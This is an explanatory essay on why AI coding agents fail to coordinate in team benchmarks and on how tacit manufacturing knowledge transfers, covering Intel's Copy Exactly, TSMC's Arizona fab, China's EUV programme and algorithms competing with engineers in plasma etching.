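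Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent said what it was doing and the other did not take this into account. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents did not share information they needed, for instance when one never answered a question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that a certain edit would cause a conflict. The other agent replied in detail, confirmed that it was about to make that edit, and then made it.

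Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to trust some of what its partner says. In successful runs, agents made more promises that a partner could rely on. They named the exact lines they would edit, both confirmed who would do what, or one offered the other a choice between two complete plans. Good human teams do similar things, and the agents did them without being prompted, though rarely.

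Human developers had little trouble splitting the work. In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for the agents. Even when each agent could add its own feature working alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Identical training gave the two agents the same general knowledge of programming, but unlike the human pairs, neither agent kept track of what the other had done since the task began.

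On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would have happened without any coordination problem if each additional agent also added a feature, since more features would have to work. If the two-agent rate means that each feature had an independent 83% chance of working (0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69), three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are well below that, so coordination seems to have become harder, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

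### Shared errors

Two copies of a model that have learned the same error are unlikely to correct each other. The radio groups benefited because their members remembered different things, whereas copies of a model start with the same information. An engineering firm could give its agents different records or use models from different developers, but the agents would then have to work with partners less like themselves.

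Even when agents disagree, they can fail to benefit from it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, an agent with the correct minority view gave way after the agents criticised one another's answers. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they fit MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in agent teams. It has three main groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The failures in CooperBench belong mostly to the second group.

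*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the failures of agent teams often mirror those of human teams but can be more common, and that agents can amplify one another's errors. In pump design, for example, a design agent and a checking agent might both make the same unrealistic assumption about the seal. A person who tests pumps might be no cleverer than the agents, but would have separate experience of how pumps leak.

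### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models seem to cooperate better. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests agents that plan physical tasks together. Across all models, average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable as the teams grew, while weaker models declined faster. Agents did better when a central system pooled their observations. Messages between separate agents made up for only part of the difference.

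*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of cooperation, but in a simpler setting. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, and could test its program only by pairing it with a copy of itself. The researchers then paired the program with one from a separate session, so the two had never played together. The table gives average scores for one version of Yokai, a card game.

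| How the player was made | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a separately made partner |
|---|---|---|
| Older method: practice with copies of itself | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Older method designed to avoid arbitrary habits | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

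The players in the top row had developed habits that worked very well within their own team but were nearly useless with anyone else. Jaravel and colleagues think inventors build up something similar over the years. The newest models lost almost nothing by changing partners, and they did not have to play worse to do so. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well with each other. In a version of the game in which players can forget cards, both models beat the average score of human pairs, although the human average comes from only 25 games.

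In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. Experienced players agree in advance on what certain hints mean. Without being told about these agreements, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 points when paired with a program that follows them. With a written description, they scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the other program scores with a copy of itself. In this case, a newcomer could learn nearly all of a team's way of working from a document, because a community of players had written it down.

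Engineering is much less tidy than these games, which have fixed rules and a score that a program can check thousands of times. Chirra and colleagues also accept that the models' shared training may have helped them arrive at the same conventions. In another of their games, Overcooked V2, GPT-6 Astra's programs beat every older method even though the model could not name any of the standard kitchen layouts, so it had probably not just memorised the solutions. But the experiment doesn't repeat CooperBench with newer models, and playing a game with a stranger is different from dividing up a design.

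### Fewer teams or bigger ones?

The case for less teamwork is that one AI system can have expertise in every specialism. A firm employs separate people for seals, castings and electronics largely because nobody has time to learn all three. A system with expertise in all three would not have to pass that knowledge between specialists. Hao Zhu, one of the leaders of the CooperBench project, told Stanford HAI that "a single model is better than two agents sharing the work". That was true of his tasks, but they were all small enough for one agent to finish, so they measured what is lost by dividing work that doesn't need to be divided.

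The opposite view is that coordination problems will return once a project is too large for one agent, or too urgent to do one step at a time. If Pratt & Whitney gave each component of its jet engine to a different agent, each would know a great deal about jet engines but would still need to find out what the others had just changed. Some systems already deal with this by having a central agent that, like a manager, plans the work and combines the results. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that coding agents declare what they intend to change, so that software can check whether their plans are compatible. The design was published before its main test had been run.

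Large teams of AI agents can work together successfully, at least in mathematics. Chirra and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents collaborated on OpenAI's recent breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem. If every extra agent cut the chance of success by a third, as in the small CooperBench trial, a team of that size would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because one agent can check another's step without knowing how it was found.

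Hardware is probably somewhere in between. Agents designing a pump could all work from one up-to-date model of it, which would avoid many of the misunderstandings in CooperBench. Software could also check immediately whether the parts fit together on screen, but it could not so easily check whether the seal will survive a few hundred heating cycles in a housing that another agent has just made thinner. That still requires a test bench, and a customer has to specify how much leakage is too much.

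## Moving chip production to a new factory: what had to travel with the people

A chip maker that opens a second factory has much more to work with than a rival that has only the pump company's file. It owns the documents, can buy the same machines and can send people who have run the process for years. Even so, new chip factories have had trouble matching the old ones. Chip makers have had to work out which details of a process matter when it moves, or find a way to move it without knowing.

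### A process with hundreds of steps

Chip factories, known as fabs, put each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed, clean the wafer and begin the next layer. Even a low failure rate at each step adds up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a process has 500 steps and that each ruins one chip in a thousand, independently of the rest. The yield is then

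0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

and if each step ruins two chips in a thousand, it drops to 0.998^500 ≈ 0.37.

The steps in chip production also affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may do no harm unless a later etch is slightly too weak. Even with one setting per step, 500 steps give about 125,000 pairs of settings that might interact, far more than engineers can test. Two machines of the same model are never identical, so a recipe that works on one may need adjusting on the other. By the 1990s circuits had become so fine that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected the result. In one case the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect.

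*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, but less than 10% once the maker has enough experience. It cites one estimate, based on a model of the market, that American and Japanese firms both had yields of about 2% when they began making an early memory chip in 1978. Four years later, the estimated yields were 26% for the American firms and 39% for the Japanese.

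### Copy Exactly

In the mid-1980s Japanese firms made chips so much better and more cheaply than Intel that some academics advised the company to give up manufacturing. In *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, a former head of manufacturing at Intel, recalls taking planeloads of staff to tour Japanese factories. After about two years they concluded that the Japanese "weren't doing anything very sophisticated or anything very secret". Intel mainly lacked discipline and statistics, so it trained the whole company in methods such as statistical process control. By 1990 Japanese executives were visiting Intel to see how it made chips. Intel seems to have learned from the tours mainly which textbook methods to take seriously, rather than anything it could not have read.

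Barrett says that moving a product between Intel's own plants was "next to impossible", because six plants that nominally ran the same technology had different equipment and recipes. The company had a word for the trouble, "refsnart", which is "transfer" spelt backwards (Chip History, *Craig Barrett*). Engineers had treated each move as a chance to improve the process, perhaps with a newer machine or a recipe that suited local habits. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) studied one generation of Intel's technology and concluded that this uncontrolled innovation could limit output. Two of the plants needed months of emergency work to catch up, and each factory in effect had to learn the same things on its own. In the next generation, a new factory took about a year to reach equivalent yields.

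Barrett called 21 senior manufacturing managers together and told them that every plant would be the same from then on. When one of them asked whether they could vote, Barrett said yes, but that he had 22 votes.

Intel's new method, called Copy Exactly, required engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. Intel would reject a different pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if an engineer showed that it gave the same pressure, because the two arrangements might behave differently as they aged or when conditions changed.

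Engineers then compared the new plant with the old one at four levels: the gases, temperatures and other inputs to each machine; the film or pattern that each step produced; small test structures on the wafer; and the finished chips. If a measurement differed, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, because that adjustment might upset something nobody was measuring. Anyone could suggest an improvement, but the plants all had to adopt it at almost the same time.

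Barrett says that Intel's plants ended up with the same paint and the same floor tiles. Copying even the paint and tiles means engineers don't have to decide which details matter. Physicists who copied a working TEA laser this closely would have got the spacing of its parts right without knowing that it mattered. The method might also have preserved the Fogbank process, but only if someone had counted the crude cleaning of an ingredient as part of it.

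Intel's engineers reported that two new factories matched the yields of the plant that had developed the process. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, they had only a short list of known differences between the plants to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. This example shows how copying the original plant could help, but the results don't show exactly how much it contributed, because they are the company's own and Intel was also improving its manufacturing in other ways at the time.

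The method also covers people. Kevin Meyer, a critic who calls it "the McDonald's of manufacturing", quotes an Intel plant manager as saying that the copy includes "what the human being does and how they interact with the machine". When the battery maker A123 moved production from South Korea to the United States, it copied its Korean operations in the same way. According to *Copy Exactly!* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it also brought a team of Korean engineers who knew the process. The method requires a working plant to copy. Intel did not use it to develop new processes, which still needed engineers to try things nobody had done before.

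### TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, has historically kept its most advanced plants in Taiwan. In 2020 it announced that it would build a plant in Arizona. It sent American recruits to Taiwan to learn in working plants, and experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona to help start the new plant.

TSMC planned to reach full production at the first plant in 2024 but postponed this to 2025. Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push*, reports that the company could not find enough skilled people to install its most advanced equipment. There were also disputes over safety and management, which led to an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. insideHPC's *TSMC in Arizona Announces Higher Yields than Fabs in Taiwan* (2024) also mentions a shortage of Americans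 with chipmaking skills. Scarce expertise therefore caused part of the delay, but nobody has published a breakdown that separates it from the usual problems of a very large construction project.

Chip production itself went more smoothly. The plant began trial production in April 2024. In October, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American division, said in a webinar that the plant's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. A participant gave the figure to Bloomberg. TSMC was expecting $6.6 billion in American grants at the time, so it had a reason to present its results favorably, and the early yield might not have lasted.

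Later reports suggest that it roughly lasted. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post from May, cites a report that yield and quality in Arizona are on a par with Taiwan's. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) says that the first plant is raising its output and contributing to profits. TSMC expects to start moving equipment into the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. In July it promised a further $100 billion for Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). That promise would be odd if the knowledge had not transferred, though subsidies and the wish to please American customers may have mattered more.

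Arizona's yields match Taiwan's, but not everything moved. TSMC still flies the finished wafers to Taiwan for packaging. An article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) gives two estimates of the extra cost of production in Arizona, 15% and 30%. It also describes an engineering school near the plant that is trying to fill the role of the 17 universities that supply TSMC with staff in Taiwan.

TSMC's Arizona factory is good evidence that a company can move a very advanced process overseas with a delay of about a year and no lasting loss of yield. But TSMC had already debugged the process in Taiwan, could buy the same machines, and had people in Arizona with experience running them. The case therefore can't show how TSMC would have managed without those people.

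### Former ASML engineers in China

China is trying to build extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, without help from the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that has mastered the technology. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. These machines, descendants of the aligners that Kasper and Canon sold, print circuits with EUV light. They make the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and they focus it with mirrors that take months to produce. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

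Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it, according to two people with knowledge of the project, who said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been "nearly impossible" without them. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses of 3 million yuan ($420,000) or more. One ASML veteran was given an identification card in a false name, and inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases.

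About 100 recent graduates take apart components from lithography machines and put them back together while a camera films each desk. They get a bonus if they succeed. The two people called this work key to the effort. It looks like an attempt to learn by hand what the drawings would not have shown, and to record it.

The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain optical systems like those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. A former ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not how Zeiss makes it. Secrecy may also hinder the programme. Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams isolated from one another, whereas the teams that designed Pratt & Whitney's jet engine had to consult each other constantly.

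Progress since then has been modest. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had still made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, which *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes as three to five years from mass production. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. The government's target for working chips from the prototype is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

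China has done better with an older type of machine, which uses deep-ultraviolet light. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a handful of machines is far from reliable production over thousands of wafers.

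The claim that the veterans were indispensable comes from anonymous sources, and nobody can check it. The broader pattern fits the bomb programmes, where experienced people seem to have helped but the work still took years. Trade restrictions have kept China from getting parts as well as people, so its slow progress can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone.

### What chip makers learn from their own output

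Economists have tried to measure how far production knowledge spreads without anyone deliberately moving it. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%, the usual figure for aircraft assembly. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

The last result may sound as if firms kept their knowledge to themselves, but rivals' output adds up. Take a firm that has made 10 million chips in an industry that has made 100 million. If each chip made elsewhere counts for a third, the firm's useful experience is

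10 + 90/3 = 40 million chips

so three-quarters of it comes from other firms. The figures don't show how the knowledge got out. If it had spread mainly through engineers who changed jobs or met informally in places like Silicon Valley, it should have spread more easily within a country than between countries. Irwin and Klenow found no such difference.

They also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. An AI system trained on the records of one process might therefore have much to relearn for the next one.

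A more recent paper, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), estimated a learning rate of about 22% from data for 2004 to 2019, and found that experience with one technology did help the same manufacturer with others. It too found that a lot of learning crossed borders. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of this learning spreads through customers and suppliers, who work with manufacturers in several countries. But firms can also choose not to share what they know. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China has struggled to catch up.

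Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, showed that the learning curve came from engineers' deliberate efforts to raise yields, not simply from making more chips. When a fab introduced a new process, its engineers had to leave the old ones to debug it, and learning on the old ones suffered. If a shortage of analysis holds yields back, AI could help by doing more of it. Engineers already use algorithms to tune individual steps.

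Hatch and Mowery also found that some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only to the place where they did so, and the firm in effect lost that knowledge when the process moved. Firms did better if they developed processes in a dedicated facility, put it near the factory and gave both the same equipment. Intel's method relies on matching the equipment. TSMC's yields suggest that a company can overcome distance, at least, if it sends enough people.

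### If everyone in the industry vanished

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has imagined every employee of the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

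Lee raised this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They discuss what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with the mines, power stations, factories and robots they run, could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

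"Decades" seems plausible for the most advanced chips, but probably too long for simpler ones. Many of the settings would survive in the machines, because fabs store their recipes. The knowledge of what to do when a machine drifts or breaks would be gone, and if the equipment makers had vanished too, they couldn't help. China has old machines to take apart and some of ASML's former staff, and still has no EUV chips, though it has to build a machine, while Lee's survivors would only have to keep existing ones running. But memory-chip makers in the 1970s took only about four years to get from a yield of 2% to an acceptable one. They had experienced engineers, but far worse instruments and no example of a finished process to work from.

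The first of Cotra's two replies is that AI systems will already have learned this work by the time anyone needs them to do it alone. Companies will use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train them on what the Taiwanese specialists do, because automating that work is profitable.

Lee wondered how profitable it would be to automate the work in a fab, since replacing the workers would save their salaries but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more fabs, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that this would be profitable, but suggested that the obstacle to building them might be expertise that is hard to write down. The delays in Arizona support both points. A shortage of people who could install the equipment delayed the plant, so automating their work would be profitable,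 and TSMC evidently could not teach that work to enough new recruits in time.

Profit gives companies a reason to try to automate this work, but Iraq's bomb programme had plenty of money and that was not enough. The incentive is also strongest where thousands of people do the same job, whereas in Lee's example thousands of people each know a different job. The firms that own the records have reasons to keep them from AI developers. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV knowledge. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added that a chip depends on many products further up the supply chain that are less rewarding to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those.

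Her second reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to have seen the work before. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Hatch and Mowery's finding supports her on this point, because a system that analysed each batch of wafers better than people do should learn faster from the same number of batches. But it would still have to wait for the wafers. If a round takes six weeks from the first step to a tested chip (an invented figure), nobody can complete more than eight or nine rounds in a year, however fast they think. A fab can try many variations side by side, and test structures provide some results earlier, so the wait constrains learning less than this suggests. How much less depends on how much a better mind can learn from each round, which neither Cotra nor Lee estimates.

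Lee and Cotra's forecasts differ more over robots than over tacit knowledge. Lee's chief doubt is about robots, which he expects to lack the dexterity, durability and low repair costs of human bodies for a long time. Cotra thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. If he is right, AI will have most of the specialists' knowledge well before there are enough robots to do the physical work.

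### Can AI copy what it learns?

Some forecasters expect AI to set off an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots. One of them argued in 2026 that tacit knowledge would be no special obstacle. The argument assumes AI that can do essentially all the work people now do remotely. Remote work also involves a lot of tacit knowledge, so such an AI must already be good at acquiring it. It could also acquire a tradesman's know-how, perhaps with many instances learning in parallel, and developers could then copy what it learned as often as they liked.

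Whether this argument assumes what it needs to show depends on what counts as remote work. A process engineer can do a good part of the job from a desk, by looking at measurements from a machine and deciding what is wrong with it. If "all remote work" includes that, the AI has overcome much of the barrier by definition. The argument then doesn't show how long that will take, so it gives no reason to doubt that tacit knowledge will delay such an AI. If "all remote work" means only ordinary office work, the conclusion doesn't follow, because office workers pick up unwritten habits mostly from messages, meetings and documents, which leave good records, while much of what a technician knows comes from the machine.

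The argument works better against the narrower view that AI will replace remote workers but that physical trades will resist automation because their skills are hard to put into words. Other skills can be hard to put into words too. But even someone who is able to learn such skills still has to learn them. The newcomers at the weapons laboratories were presumably very good at learning, and by one estimate they still took five years to become useful.

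The strongest argument that AI could overcome this barrier is that AI systems can be copied. Before Copy Exactly, every Intel plant went through much the same learning curve, and new engineers everywhere still repeat some of it. An AI system that had learned to maintain one etching machine could be running in every fab the next day, and it would not retire. No one would have to put what it had learned into words, just as no one at Intel had to explain the purpose of the bends in a pipe to copy them.

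What an AI system learned at one plant might not apply at the next. Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge was useful only where engineers had developed it, and Irwin and Klenow found that little knowledge carried over to the next generation of chips. A copied system would therefore work best in a factory identical to the one where it had learned. Elsewhere it would start with a large advantage over a new recruit but still have something to learn about each machine, and a new process would need fresh trials at any plant. Copying would save the most for a company that built many identical plants and the least for one developing something new.

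Nobody in this debate has worked out how large either would be. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It criticises, for example, Cotra's prediction that an AI civilisation would likely have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop it. It could think of only one public example, a study of solar power built by robots.

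Lee's empty fabs would also be worth studying. A researcher could choose one existing process, count the repairs and adjustments it needs in a month, find out how many of them the staff make from written instructions, and ask how many rounds of wafers an AI would need to learn the rest. Cotra wants something similar, a map of which tasks people and machines now do at TSMC and in the rest of the supply chain. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

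## Plasma etching: process engineers against algorithms

Lam Research, an American company that makes machines for chip factories, has counted trials in this way for a single production step. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms to develop the same etching process while spending the least on trials.

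### The game

Plasma etching removes the material that the resist leaves exposed, using gases that radio-frequency power has turned into a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive fragments. Players in the game had to find a recipe for etching a hole about 200 nanometres wide, and more than ten times as deep, in a film of silicon dioxide. A recipe is a set of values for the machine's 11 controls: the pressure, two power levels, the flows of five gases, two settings for pulsing the power, and the temperature of the wafer.

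A recipe succeeded only if it met all six targets, which covered the depth and shape of the hole, the speed of etching and the amount of resist left. These targets conflict. Some of the gases both etch the oxide and leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the resist and the walls of the hole. Too much coating blocks the hole, while too little lets it widen.

The game took place in a simulator, so every player faced the same process and the researchers could repeat the game hundreds of times. After each batch of recipes, players received the measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Kanarik and colleagues estimated these amounts from real costs. Of 35,000 recipes they tried at random, only about one met the targets.

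### Engineers and algorithms alone

Six of the players were process engineers with doctorates, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three others had no relevant experience. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that this engineer used 84 recipes, which would cost exactly $105,000 if tested in 21 batches of four.

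Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. They gained most at the start, when they could use their knowledge of plasmas to rule out most of the possibilities. Everyone slowed down near the target. The engineers nearly always changed only one or two controls at a time, and they struggled to meet all six targets together. Kanarik said in a Silicon Semiconductor interview, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), that experience made no difference near the target and that players seemed to be "shooting in the dark".

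The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how well each untried recipe will do and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm then picks the next recipe to try, favouring those with good predicted results or high uncertainty. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each. Every run began with 32 random recipes and no information about etching, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They stopped all but one of the others at $105,000. They let that one continue until it reached the target, at a cost of $739,000, or 385 recipes if the first 32 counted as one batch. The algorithm therefore did far better than chance, but still needed more than four times as many recipes as the engineer.

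### Handing over partway

Kanarik and colleagues then had the algorithms take over from the best engineer at one of five points in the game, using the engineer's best results so far and the ranges in which the engineer would have searched. When the hand-over came at the earliest point, the algorithms still usually spent more than the engineer alone. Total costs fell as the hand-over moved later, up to the middle point, and then rose because the engineer's further trials cost money without helping the algorithms much. With a hand-over at the middle point, the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone.

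The engineers' search ranges suggest how experience saved trials. According to Gu and colleagues, players could set the pressure anywhere from 5 to 120 millitorr, but senior engineers looked only between 12 and 30. They also narrowed the ranges of nine other controls and fixed the last one, which left less than one part in 30,000 of the original space. About one random recipe in 370 met the targets within these ranges, compared with one in 35,000 across the full space. Because the success rate rose only about 95-fold while the space shrank more than 30,000-fold, the ranges seem to have excluded nearly all the recipes that would have worked. The engineers only needed to know one region where good recipes were fairly common.

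The best time for the engineer to hand over to the algorithm should depend on what trials cost, although Kanarik and colleagues did not vary the price. The game's costs did not include the engineer's pay. If that pay were $10,000 for the project, an invented figure, the engineer alone would cost $115,000 at the original prices and the algorithm alone $739,000, so the engineer's experience would be well worth paying for. If each recipe and each batch cost $1 instead of $1,000, the engineer would cost $10,105 and the algorithm $739, and the company would do best to leave the whole search to the algorithm.

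Each simulated trial in the game took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, so 385 of them would take less than three days. If the simulator had been accurate enough to replace real wafers, the engineer's experience would have saved little more than computing time. But Lam had adjusted it only until it reproduced real results qualitatively. That was enough for a fair game, though not for choosing a production recipe.

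The cost comparison also depends on how trials are charged. After the first 32 recipes, the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers paid about $1,250 per recipe because they spread the batch charge over several recipes. Without that charge, the algorithm's long run would have cost 4.6 times as much as the engineer's, instead of seven times.

The exact savings are uncertain because the game involved only one process and six engineers, and Kanarik and colleagues identified the best hand-over point only afterwards. Kanarik said a wide range of hand-over points would still have saved money. She also said Lam was already using the method on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

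### Language models as a source of experience

The 2023 algorithms had to learn everything about etching from their own trials. Kanarik and colleagues expected that engineers could hand over to the algorithms earlier if the algorithms were given some of the engineers' knowledge. Language models now provide a way to supply such knowledge, because they have learned a good deal about these processes from text.

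*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) tested this on another kind of recipe, which alters the mask to compensate for how light distorts the printed pattern. These recipes can contain thousands of lines of special rules. The researchers gave a language model process manuals and tools for examining the layout, and it wrote down lessons from each trial. Every method had ten simulated trials on each of 20 layouts. The worst printing error on a layout initially averaged 20.2 nanometres. Bayesian optimisation reduced this average to 19.8 and the language model reduced it to 10.5.

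The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation, which could adjust only general settings, while the language model could also add rules for particular patterns. But six other language-model agents that could make the same kinds of changes got no lower than 17.1, so general knowledge was evidently not enough without the right tools and guidance. The best model was also fairly small, with 27 billion parameters.

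*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) also found that knowing roughly where to start saves trials. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are now old models, had to tune a simulated process that builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. They had no data on the process and needed about 5 to 26 trials on average. A first guess close to the right exposure times typically cut that number by about half. From a poor first guess, the models sometimes stopped too early, and in one case GPT-5's average film growth was only 86% of the maximum.

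Language models may have the same weakness in fine tuning as the engineers. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) compares methods for choosing ingredients and their proportions. After five trials, the language model alone did best in 14 of 24 categories. After 20 trials, a combination in which the model chose what to vary and Bayesian optimisation chose the amounts beat the model alone in 20 of the 24 categories. This resembles the result of Lam's game, with the language model in the engineer's place.

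Other results are less clear. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites work in which a language model alone matched or beat such combinations in some settings. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, and a language model reached the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. Mixing dyes is much easier than etching, but the trials were physical.

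Nobody seems to have repeated Lam's contest with the newest language models. Gu and colleagues report that their method, which doesn't use a language model, needed five trials, against 84 for the senior engineer. But they tested it on synthetic data and took the engineer's figure from Lam's contest, so the method and the engineer did not face the same task.

### Trials on real machines

An algorithm has beaten an engineer on a real industrial machine without the engineer tuning it first. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for setting up a machine that cuts finished wafers into chips with a laser. An expert usually takes two to four weeks to set up the machine for a new product. The algorithm had to set 11 controls and needed only a technician to run the machine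 and take measurements.

| Who developed the process | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| Engineer, from a standard recipe | 3.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.25 |
| Algorithm, then engineer | 4.03 |

All three processes met the quality requirements. In the last row, an engineer took over from the algorithm, the reverse of the order that won Lam's game. Leeftink and colleagues did not test an algorithm taking over from an engineer, so they did not show which order is better. The algorithm also benefited from some prior experience, since experts had decided how much weight to give each aim and an earlier run on plain silicon had provided some information about the machine.

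The algorithm probably owes much of its success to trials that needed little time and material. It ran 174 trials in about three weeks on only four wafers, because it could test many settings on different parts of the same wafer. It left the slow tests of chip strength until it had found a promising range of settings. Some of its best settings contradicted engineers' rules of thumb, which fits the evidence from Lam's game that experience can lead engineers to rule out good recipes along with bad ones.

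Language models have also begun to run such machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote recipes for a machine that deposits thin films. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent started from deposition rates in the laboratory's archive, which should have brought it within about 0.5% of that thickness, but its error was 20%. Feedback from measurements reduced the error to 2.26% and then to 0.79%, well within the 3% limit.

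The researchers had planned to compare the agent's mirror with one made from a person's recipe, but they never made the second mirror, so it is unclear how much of the first error was the agent's fault. The archive's only record of the recipe for its best sample was a note that it repeated an earlier run, and one file was attached to the wrong sample. People also had to add process knowledge that the records lacked, such as a check that both plasmas were lit before any material reached the mirror. But two rounds of feedback were enough to correct the thickness, and nobody had to explain what had been wrong with the original rates.

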